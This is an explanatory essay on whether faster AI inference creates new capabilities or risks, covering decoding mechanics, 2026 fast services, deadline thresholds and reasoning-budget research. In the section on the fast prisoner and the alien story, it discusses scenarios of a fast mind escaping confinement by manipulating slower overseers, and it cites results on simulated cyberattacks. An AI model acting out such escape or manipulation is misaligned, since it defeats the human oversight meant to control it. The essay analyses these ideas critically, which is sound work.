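# Whether faster AI inference could create new capabilities or risks

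## What does it mean to run the same model faster, and how fast do models run today?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Its speed depends on the chips, the software and how many customers share a machine. A company can change all three without altering the trained model, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each began selling a single model at more than one speed. The obvious benefit is a shorter wait for the same answer, but some abilities and some dangers may also appear only above a certain speed. A translator who needs a minute for each sentence can translate a novel but is too slow to interpret a live interview, however well she knows both languages. It is easy to misjudge whether AI models have similar speed thresholds, because the fastest systems on the market often run different models.

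### How a model generates text

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

A model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start, so the hardware can work on thousands of them in parallel. It then generates the response one token at a time. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Extra chips can shorten each step, but they cannot start on token 500 early because it depends on token 499.

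Vendors quote several measures of speed. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that a model generates for one request. Latency is the time from a request to the response, and it includes the time to first token, which is the wait before any output appears. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a system generates for all users combined. A company that doubles its machines doubles its throughput, but this may not shorten the wait for each customer.

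For a single response the relation is roughly

latency = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ output speed).

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the first appears after two seconds. At 54 tokens per second, the whole response takes 20.5 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, it takes 3.3 seconds. Output is about fourteen times as fast, but the total wait shrinks only about sixfold because the initial two seconds don't change. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates tokens 2.5 times as fast, but Anthropic does not promise the same improvement in time to first token, according to a summary of its documentation in dogwiz blog's *Fast Mode* (2026). For applications that call tools, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* recommends keeping one connection open across turns, which removes a delay that faster token generation would not reduce.

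### Why moving data sets the pace

One might expect arithmetic to be the bottleneck. For a single request it usually isn't. To generate one token, the chip has to bring the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and for the next token it has to bring them all over again. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, writing for the chip maker Cerebras, calls fast inference "a data movement problem" for this reason. Cerebras sells a remedy, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, but a short calculation bears it out. The ceiling on output speed is

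output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Take a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which makes 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second. One chip's bandwidth therefore allows about 24 tokens per second, with 42 milliseconds of reading for each token. The arithmetic for that token, about two operations per weight, would keep the same chip busy for something like 0.14 milliseconds. The circuits spend more than 99% of their time waiting. (Some models use only a part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

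In practice, operators split such a model across several chips to combine their bandwidth. Eight H100s have a ceiling of about 190 tokens per second, and passing results between the chips reduces it.

The idle circuits also explain why speed costs money. Once the weights have arrived, the chip can use them for many requests at a time, so operators group requests into batches. But the chip also has to read each request's own data, the stored intermediate results for its text so far. If these come to 10 gigabytes per request, a plausible size for a long document, a lone request on the eight chips needs 150 gigabytes per token and runs at up to 179 tokens per second. With fourteen requests in the batch, each step moves 280 gigabytes. Each customer then gets about 96 tokens per second, but the machine as a whole generates 1,340. Serving one customer alone nearly doubles that customer's speed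 but cuts the machine's total output by a factor of 7.5, so each token costs more to generate.

Cerebras increases memory bandwidth, the other term in the formula. Er explains that it builds each chip from a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights stay on the chip and tokens pass through a row of wafers, each holding some of the model's layers. The 70-billion-weight model would need four wafers. In *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, a running log of fast models, the programmer Willison (2026) records that Cerebras's initial figure for a model of that size was 450 tokens per second in August 2024. If each token required reading all the weights, at two bytes each, that speed would take 63 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about as much as nineteen H100s provide.

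### Speed-ups that leave the model alone

Faster memory, more chips per copy of the model, smaller batches and better software can all make a model run faster without changing the computation it performs. Different hardware may round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but there is no reason to expect this to make the model more or less capable.

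Speculative decoding also counts as running the same model faster, even though it uses a second, weaker model. It exploits the difference between the two phases of a request, because a large model can check several tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one by one.

1. A small, fast draft model generates a few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The large model processes all four in a single parallel pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The pass yields the large model's own probabilities at each position, for little more than the cost of generating one token.
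3. The software goes through the draft from left to right. If the large model gives a token the probability *p* and the draft model gave it *q*, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). It always keeps a token that the large model likes at least as well as the draft model did.
4. At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*), that is, from the tokens that the draft model had underrated.
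5. If all four tokens pass, the large model's probabilities for the next position supply a fifth token for free.

The acceptance rule makes the method exact. A given token can come out in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the software accept it, which happens with probability *q* × min(1, *p*/*q*) = min(*p*, *q*). Or the software may reject the draft and draw the token as the replacement. The overall chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, *p* − *q*) over all tokens. The token's probability of being drawn as the replacement is its own max(0, *p* − *q*) divided by that same sum, so the sum cancels and the second route contributes max(0, *p* − *q*). Together the routes give min(*p*, *q*) + max(0, *p* − *q*) = *p*, the probability that the large model would have used on its own, so a bad draft model slows generation without lowering the quality of the output.

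How much time the method saves depends on how often the draft is right. If each drafted token passes with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a draft of four yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. If the four draft steps together take a fifth as long as such a pass, generation is about 2.8 times faster. The speedup is larger for predictable text, such as routine code, than for surprising text, which is one reason to take "up to" seriously in a vendor's speed claim. The guarantee holds only for the exact rule. An operator who accepts drafted tokens that are merely close enough gets more speed but is in effect running a slightly different model.

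### Speed-ups that change the model

A second way to speed up a model, according to the formula above, is to read fewer bytes. Quantization does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the bytes read to a quarter, but it also rounds every weight, so the result is strictly a different model. Mild rounding may do no measurable harm, but heavy rounding often does, and only testing can show whether it has. The start-up Taalas is an extreme example. Willison reported in February 2026 that its custom hardware runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas describes its version as "aggressively quantized", with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights.

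A developer can also train a smaller model, often by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Willison points out that OpenAI's announcement described GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, released for programming in February 2026, as a smaller, text-only version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is the example most likely to mislead, because its name suggests the same model running faster. It started at 1,000 tokens per second and passed 1,200 within ten days. Its speed has at least two causes, its smaller size and the Cerebras hardware it ran on, so one can infer little about the effect of either. Willison gave both models his usual test, which is to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The regular model was much slower and drew a much better pelican. One drawing is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect from a smaller model.

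Diffusion models generate many tokens at once instead of one at a time. In the account Willison quotes, such a model starts with a text made entirely of blanks and predicts them all in parallel. The first guesses are mostly gibberish, so the software keeps perhaps a tenth of them and runs the model again with those in place. After ten passes the text is complete, however many tokens it has. Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens per second in May 2025, and in June 2026 its open successor, DiffusionGemma, generated 2,409 tokens for him in 4.4 seconds. Google presented Gemini Diffusion as comparable to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time. These systems are evidence of what fast models can do, but they can't show what a given model gains from speed, because there is no slow version of the same model to compare them with.

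### The fast services of 2026

The clearest real example of one model running at two speeds dates from August 2026. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). These figures imply about 54 tokens per second for Standard, but this is only a rough estimate because both are maxima. Er writes that the fast version loses no quality, citing a Cerebras test on a set of professional tasks, where whole tasks finished 5.6 times as fast at equal quality.

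We have only the two companies' word that the two versions are the same model. Models with the same name can behave differently. Willison notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model, performed inconsistently across hosting companies. Nothing in particular suggests a problem with Ultrafast, and a frontier model offered at two speeds, one fourteen times as fast as the other, is about as good a natural experiment as the industry has produced.

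It was also available only to a select group of customers, though OpenAI said that access would grow with capacity. The services that followed were slower but easier to buy. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast arrived on 29 September. Its top speed in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, is 300 tokens per second, according to マイナビニュース's *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026), a Japanese news report. Individuals could use it there only on a new plan at $500 a month. This version runs on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, credits the gain to software that exploits those chips, and quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the company's internal models helped optimize it. Harris writes for Nvidia, but if the account is right, large speed-ups do not require unusual hardware. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, got its own Ultrafast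 version on 9 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a tier slower than Ultrafast that runs at up to 2.5 times Standard speed. The company's *Flagship models* lists prices for most of these services. The table below compares them with two similar offers from other companies, Anthropic's fast mode and a "turbo" version of Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In every row, the seller presents the fast version as the same model.

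| Service | Top output speed | Price against Standard | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 turbo (August 2025) | 4×, or 40 tokens/s | 2× at launch, 4× from September 2025 | Willison |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5× | 6× after a short discount | Willison |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode (July 2026) | 2.5× | 2× | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (August 2026) | 14×, or 750 tokens/s | none listed | OpenAI |
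| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (September 2026) | 8× in Codex, or 300 tokens/s; 6× in the API | 6× | マイナビニュース, OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast (October 2026) | 8× | 6× | 凤凰网 |

(The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.) A speed multiple means little by itself. Kimi K2 turbo, the fast version of Kimi K2, was slower than the Standard service of GPT-5.6 Sol.

By November 2026, OpenAI's price list also included Ultrafast rates for the next pair of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at three times the Standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's Ultrafast rate was set at $120 per million output tokens at first and then $240, compared with $40 at Standard speed. The hourly cost of continuous use rises by more than the price per token, because a faster model also generates more tokens per hour. An agent (a model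 that runs in a loop, chooses actions and uses tools) that generated without pause on GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast in the API could cost 36 times as much per hour as on Standard, because it would generate six times as many tokens at six times the price.

These speeds are all maximums. OpenAI warns that it may serve some Fast mode requests at Standard speed and price when a customer's traffic grows too quickly, and it gives no latency guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs are aiming for a higher speed of up to 3,000 tokens per second by sending each phase of a request to the kind of chip that suits it best, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

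### Faster than anyone reads

A person reads about 250 words per minute, according to Andrew Ng's *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*. That is 5.6 tokens per second, at three quarters of a word per token. GPT-5.6 Sol generates text nearly ten times as fast as that at Standard speed, and about 135 times as fast at Ultrafast. For someone who reads every word, the extra speed has almost no benefit once the text begins to appear.

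Ng raises this objection himself and answers that much of what a model generates is never read by anyone. A model may work through a problem in a long stretch of text, called reasoning tokens, before it replies, and an agent may draft, call tools, check the results and revise. He thinks such a process could easily run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before the user sees anything. Generating 200,000 tokens takes just over an hour at 54 tokens per second and about four and a half minutes at 750.

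OpenAI says in its announcement that with Ultrafast's speed, "new kinds of work become possible". Testing that claim requires holding constant the other things that tend to change with speed. Er's statement that Ultrafast runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 compares two different models, so any difference in what they can do may come from their weights. Running more copies of a model raises throughput without making any copy think faster, so a thousand slow agents can still do a great deal in an hour. Letting an agent act without asking for approval removes a human delay, whatever the model's output speed.

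Running the same model faster means changing only the number of tokens it generates per second, say from 50 to 750, while keeping the weights, prompt, tools, permissions and number of copies fixed. The fast copy finishes the same number of tokens sooner, and can generate fifteen times as many in the same time. The question is whether it can then do anything, or cause any harm, that the slow copy would not have reached by running longer.

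## Can speed alone add an ability, or does it only bring the same result sooner?

One argument that speed adds only convenience is that a slow computer can carry out every step a fast one can, in the same order, so it can compute anything the fast one can, given enough time. If a task takes *n* steps and a machine does *r* of them per second, the machine finishes after *n*/*r* seconds. Its speed affects only when the result arrives. For example, the Standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol should write the same text, apart from rounding effects, if they get the same prompt and the same random numbers for drawing tokens.

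This computability argument holds as long as the slow machine has enough memory, somebody keeps it running until it finishes, its input doesn't change in the meantime, and the answer is still useful when it arrives. The argument that speed can add new abilities depends on situations where one of these conditions fails.

### A fast dog and a fast prisoner

A thought experiment in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) extends the argument from computers to minds. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expected the answer to be no. The dog would have more thoughts per hour, but none that required human intelligence. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He kept "strong superhumanity" for something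 better in kind, though he found it hard to say what that would be like.

The same essay also suggests that speed alone can add an ability, using an example in which a prisoner no cleverer than the jailers escapes by thinking faster. Vinge was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them. Imagine, Vinge wrote, that you are locked in your house with only limited data access to the outside, and that your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Five years for you would be about two and a half minutes for them.

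The two cases are compatible because a human prisoner can already make plans and persuade people given enough time, which speed provides, while a dog can't do algebra in any amount of time. What a fast copy of a model can do therefore depends on what the slow copy would achieve if left running for a very long time. If the slow copy makes progress on a problem for a thousand tokens and then starts repeating itself, a hundredfold speed-up only makes it reach that point sooner.

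### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, he described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, and it need not be fast. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands. But Bostrom held that they have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough researcher could spend subjective centuries designing a better mind.

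This claim requires a mind that is already good at research. Vinge's dog would never design a better dog, however fast it thought. Vinge added that this might change if the dog's mind were first "cleverly rewired", but somebody else would have to do the rewiring. Equal indirect reach is plausible for a mind that can do research, though even that mind would have to wait for any experiment that takes years. The ability in question would also belong to the new system, so it would not show that the old one had gained anything from running faster except the time to build a successor.

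The guide compares speed with numbers using the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately find it only slightly sooner than one would. A single fast worker can also do the work of ten by taking the parts in turn, but ten workers can't replace a fast one when each step needs the result of the step before. The one advantage the guide gives for a group is that its members bring different knowledge and approaches. That advantage is smaller for copies of one AI model, because they all have the same weights.

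How much would a very fast mind get done? A passage of the book that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces considers a software emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times the speed of the biological original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom then has a friend of the ten-thousandfold mind drop a teacup. The mind watches the cup descend for several hours, with time to read a couple of scientific papers, take a nap and order a replacement. (A one-metre fall would really last about 75 minutes at that speed.)

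In Bostrom's teacup example, a fast mind has time to order a replacement while the cup is still falling. It can't catch the cup without a hand as fast as its thoughts, and moving a hand a hundred times as fast takes ten thousand times the kinetic energy. Ordering the replacement during the fall gains little, since the new cup arrives less than a second earlier than if the mind had waited for the crash. The mind can, however, finish a thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might partly get around its physical limits by being very small or living in a virtual world.

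Slow-motion film can make commuters on a station platform look like statues, but it is a poor guide to how easily fast machines could deal with people. The comparison often comes with a ratio of ten million, which is roughly how much faster electronic components switch than neurons fire. That ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine thinks. An H100 runs through more than a billion clock cycles per second, but it spends tens of millions of them fetching a large model's weights for a single token. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's 135-fold lead over a human reader is some 74,000 times smaller than ten million. A camera also only has to record people, while a machine dealing with them has to work out what to do.

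### Aliens and robot hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* puts humanity in the position of the fast prisoner. The stars begin to flicker, sending coded pictures at one bit per second. The senders are aliens who run our universe on their computer, and they are so slow that ten years pass for us between pictures. Humanity uses the time to work out the aliens' physics, then their psychology, then how to talk its way onto their internet and build machines in their world. The escape takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, which means humanity runs about sixty billion times faster.

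The story is a weak argument about speed alone because its humans have other advantages. Their average IQ is 140, nearly all the planet's brainpower goes into the first message, and the aliens are dim ("Their Einsteins may be our undergrads"). The story combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's closing line credits the humans with being smarter as well as faster. But at the aliens' pace, the same humans would have needed half a billion alien years to escape, and it's hard to believe that no alien would have checked on them in that time. Speed therefore seems necessary in the story, though it isn't sufficient.

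Yudkowsky mainly argues that people could learn far more from their data with more thought, but he also says there is a limit. One more bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and no one can learn about a quantity from data that have no correlation with it. For example, thinking for a million years about nine tosses of a fair coin would not help anyone predict the tenth.

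In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern argues that the speed, accuracy or power, and intelligence of a controller (whatever steers a machine) can each substitute for the others. A crude robot arm with a stupid controller can do startling things if it corrects itself every millisecond or so. But it can take a lot of one to replace a little of another, and Gwern concedes that a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed. This fits with Vinge's view of the dog. A dog's mind running a thousand times faster still wouldn't know algebra, but it would be very hard to fool with a fake throw.

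Gwern also speculates that a program-writing task that takes a fast model 1.5 seconds might one day take ten milliseconds. Several of the steps he proposes, such as pruning and distilling, would change the model, so the 150-fold gain would not come entirely from running the same model faster. He doubts that anyone needs complicated programs that quickly.

### Three ways for a result to be out of reach

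These writers mean three different things when they call something impossible for a slow mind. Suppose a result takes *n* steps and has to exist by a deadline *D*. A machine that runs *r* steps per unit of time succeeds if *n*/*r* ≤ *D*, so its speed must be at least *n*/*D*. The three meanings differ in *n* and in where the deadline comes from.

Some results are impossible at any speed, because no finite number of steps produces them. The standard example is a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A second program could then run H on its own code and do the opposite of H's output, stopping if the output is "runs forever" and running forever if the output is "stops". H would be wrong about that second program no matter how fast H ran, so H can't exist.

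Some results are possible in principle but not within a lifetime or a budget. Anyone who can follow written instructions could, in principle, run a language model with pencil and paper. But a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, so a person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need about 4,400 years to finish the first token. Similarly, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that copying out the contents of a modern PC's memory by hand would probably take longer than a lifetime. Faster inference may bring a long task within a customer's lifetime but put it beyond their budget, since a service like GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast charges six times the Standard price per token.

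Finally, a result may be impossible because the situation changes or a rival acts first. Gwern's example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It detects the shape the human's fingers are starting to form and throws the shape that beats it, quickly enough to look simultaneous. It may win every round, though its strategy is just three simple rules. A computer that works out the winning shape one second too late loses, and running it longer doesn't help because the round is over.

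The computability argument establishes only what is impossible at any speed. With no deadline, the two machines do have the same abilities. If the argument also applied to the other two cases, a patient clerk with enough paper could do everything that GPT-6 Astra can. In ordinary usage, the slow robot is unable to win, just as a goalkeeper is unable to save penalties if he always dives the right way one second after the ball has gone in. A sceptic may reply that the robot has the ability to win and lacks only the time, but this is partly a dispute about the word "ability".

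### When does a little more speed make a sudden difference?

Every task with a deadline has a critical speed of *n*/*D*, where *n* is the number of tokens the answer takes and *D* is the time allowed. For example, if an answer takes 10,000 tokens and is due in a minute, the critical speed is about 167 tokens per second. A model that would get the answer right always fails at 160 tokens per second because it misses the deadline, but always succeeds at 170.

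Over many tasks, how suddenly the success rate rises with speed depends on how much the tasks vary in length. If all of them take between 9,000 and 11,000 tokens, the success rate climbs from zero to 100% between 150 and 183 tokens per second, which would look like a sudden jump on most graphs. If they range from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the climb takes place between 17 and 1,667 tokens per second, and each doubling of speed adds 15 percentage points. Going from 54 to 750 tokens per second, the two speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, would then raise a model's success rate from about 26% to 83% without a sudden jump.

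Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden jumps in ability are real, although their subject was larger models and not faster ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. Take a test that gives credit only if all 50 tokens of an answer are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*⁵⁰:

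| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 50 | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

The middle column shows the model improving steadily, although the last column alone makes it look as if the model gained an ability quite suddenly.

The objection explains a lot, but probably not everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, which is a continuous score. Performance still improved abruptly once the models' training error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random starting points, using a continuous score based on each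 answer's worst token, and the scores still fell into separate clusters.

Researchers also disagree about how big a jump has to be to count. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes a test that requires the gap between the best and worst results to be 100 times the median step from one result to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a ratio of only 8.5, so the leap from 20% to 90% doesn't count. Anyone who applied this test to a model run at just four speeds could miss a jump in the same way.

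Not all of this applies to speed. The abrupt changes that still appear under continuous scoring arise during training, when a model's weights come to encode something new. Running a finished model faster changes neither its weights nor the probability it gives to each token, so any abrupt change that comes from speed must come from the task.

We can therefore apply the scoring objection fairly simply, by replacing pass-or-fail with a continuous measure, such as how late the answer arrives, and asking whether anything outside the score still changes abruptly. Our 10,000-token answer takes 62.5 seconds at 160 tokens per second and 58.8 seconds at 170. If an examiner chose a one-minute limit because it was a round number, the jump from fail to pass is an artefact, and the real difference is 3.7 seconds. If an auction closes after one minute, the slower bid is worthless, and a graph of lateness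 would hide that. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar complaint about giving partial credit for nearly correct answers. On a word-unscrambling task, the smoother score was a poor guide to exact matches, which are presumably what people care about.

A sharp change can also occur without a deadline, when a problem grows while nobody is dealing with it. Suppose a fire doubles in area every minute, and a crew puts out 60% of it on each visit. If the crew returns every 72 seconds, each round of growth and firefighting leaves the fire about 8% smaller, and after an hour it is down to 1.5% of its original size. If the crew returns every 90 seconds, each round leaves it 13% larger, and after an hour it has grown about 139-fold, given enough fuel. The tipping point is at 79 seconds. Area is a continuous measure, so the sharp change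 doesn't come from how the outcome is scored. A second crew visiting in between would also have controlled the fire, so even a real threshold like this one requires a faster crew only when the work can't be shared.

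## How much better can a faster model think before the same deadline?

One use OpenAI lists for Ultrafast is helping engineers find the likely cause of a website outage while it is still going on. If the engineers can wait one minute, GPT-5.6 Sol can generate about 3,240 tokens at its Standard speed of 54 tokens per second, or 45,000 at 750 tokens per second. The extra tokens let the model check its first idea against the logs, and try another if the first is wrong, before it has to answer.

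The fast copy can have more than 14 times as many tokens for reasoning, because both copies also need tokens for the answer. If the answer takes 1,000 tokens, the slow copy has 2,240 left for reasoning and the fast copy has 44,000, about 20 times as many. With a 20-second deadline, the slow copy has only 80 left and the fast copy has 14,000.

How much this improves the answer depends on how accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning. A common pattern is a roughly fixed gain for each doubling. If each doubling adds *b* percentage points, running *s* times as fast adds

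gain = *b* × log₂(*s*).

A fourteenfold speedup is 3.8 doublings. At five percentage points per doubling, a model that gets 40% of questions right before the deadline at Standard speed would get 59% right at Ultrafast speed. A service 2.5 times as fast as Standard would add only 6.6 points. Under this rule, going from 375 to 750 tokens per second adds the same five points as going from 54 to 108.

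### What extra reasoning has bought

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured such curves for six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes these results along with others on cybersecurity, and a separate AISI study covers simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system.

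| Task | Change in token budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 million to 10 million | about 25% better |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1 million to 5 million | about 22% better |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | tasks solved 80% of the time grow from 2 to 14 hours of human work |
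| Simulated cyberattacks | 10 million to 100 million | up to 59% better |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | beyond the usual budget | no further gain |

If the software-engineering gain were the same for each doubling of the budget, a 14-fold budget would add about 29%. On the short cybersecurity tasks, 20 times the tokens made it possible to solve tasks seven times as long, so 14 times the tokens would make it possible to solve tasks between five and six times as long. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that tasks which take people ten times as long need about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. At that rate, 14 times the tokens would be enough for tasks about nine times as long, a somewhat larger gain than on the cybersecurity tasks.

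These are estimates of how much speed could help, because the AISI experiments limited tokens, not time. The token budgets also include text the model reads, which is processed much faster than new text is generated, so dividing a budget by output speed doesn't give the hours a run would take. In some runs, software checked each answer, showed the model whether it was right, and let it try again, which is rarely possible in an emergency.

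Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal, has a time limit in real minutes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. The paper also compared GPT-5.4's results in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of harness made a difference of 20 percentage points at the normal time limit, but none when the limit was extended. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the extension cut the difference from 30 points to 5. The weights were the same in each comparison, so much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in pace. That pace depended only partly on output speed, because it also depended on how each harness worked.

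Developers also let users choose a level of reasoning effort, which gives a rougher curve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. But it scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, more than at low effort. The maximum setting also cost less in total than the low one, so higher effort evidently didn't mean more tokens overall, perhaps because a model that thinks more wastes fewer moves.

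More inference can also substitute for more training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. At that rate, 14 times the reasoning has the same effect as about 6.6 times the training compute, as long as more reasoning still improves performance.

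### Why more copies can't always replace speed

Fourteen copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at Standard speed together generate 756 tokens per second, slightly more than one copy on Ultrafast. Whether they are as useful depends on how much each step of the problem relies on the results of earlier steps.

Adding up a million numbers is easy to split among many processors. Half a million processors each add one pair, a quarter of a million add the resulting pairs, and after 20 such rounds one number is left. Doubling the list adds only one round. Computer scientists put this problem in the class NC. Roughly, a problem is in NC if the number of rounds grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and the number of processors grows no faster than some power of the size. NC is part of the class P, which contains every problem that a single processor can solve in a number of steps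 that grows no faster than some power of the size.

Evaluating a circuit of logic gates is in P but seems much harder to divide among workers. Each gate outputs yes or no depending on the gates before it, and the task is to find the last gate's output. One worker can go through the gates in order, but extra workers help only with gates that don't depend on each other.

This task is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If anyone found a way to solve it in few rounds, every problem in P could be solved in few rounds, and NC and P would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that no such way exists, but nobody has proved it, so it is also unproven that some problems are inherently serial, meaning that no reasonable number of helpers can solve them quickly.

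*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, arguing that for many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, more parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more serial steps. The paper defines serial problems using the complexity class TC, which as a whole is the same as NC. One of its examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off according to eight simple rules about their neighbours. Finding a cell's state after many updates is P-complete, so probably no general shortcut avoids simulating the updates in order.

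A language model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so each pass has a fixed number of serial steps, however hard the question. The model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning, because each new token adds a pass that can build on the earlier ones. Faster output therefore lets a model take more serial steps before a deadline, but running extra copies doesn't.

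Diffusion models are an exception to this link between tokens and steps. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated passes add only a fixed amount of serial computation to a standard diffusion model, however many passes it makes. The proof assumes a well-trained model and an output whose complexity doesn't grow, so it may not cover long texts. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Gemini Diffusion's 857 tokens per second as 857 reasoning steps per second.

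Liu and colleagues concede that their argument is about the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general while most of the instances people care about have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They compare school mathematics to evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete in general, but a typical school exercise has only a handful of steps. The theory also describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, so we need experiments to find out whether a 14-fold speed-up matters for a particular task.

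### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem that a model can solve only by following connections. For example, there might be two separate chains of randomly labelled points, each with 100 links. The model gets an unordered list of the links, a starting point at the end of one chain, and two candidate endpoints, and must work out which candidate is connected to the start. If each reasoning step lets it look up one point's neighbours, it can always find the answer in 99 steps. With 49 or fewer, it can't yet have connected the start to either candidate, so its answer is a coin toss. Voting among any number of copies that stop after 49 steps doesn't help, because they are all guessing. If a model has time for only 49 steps before a deadline, running it slightly more than twice as fast would therefore let it find the answer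 instead of guessing.

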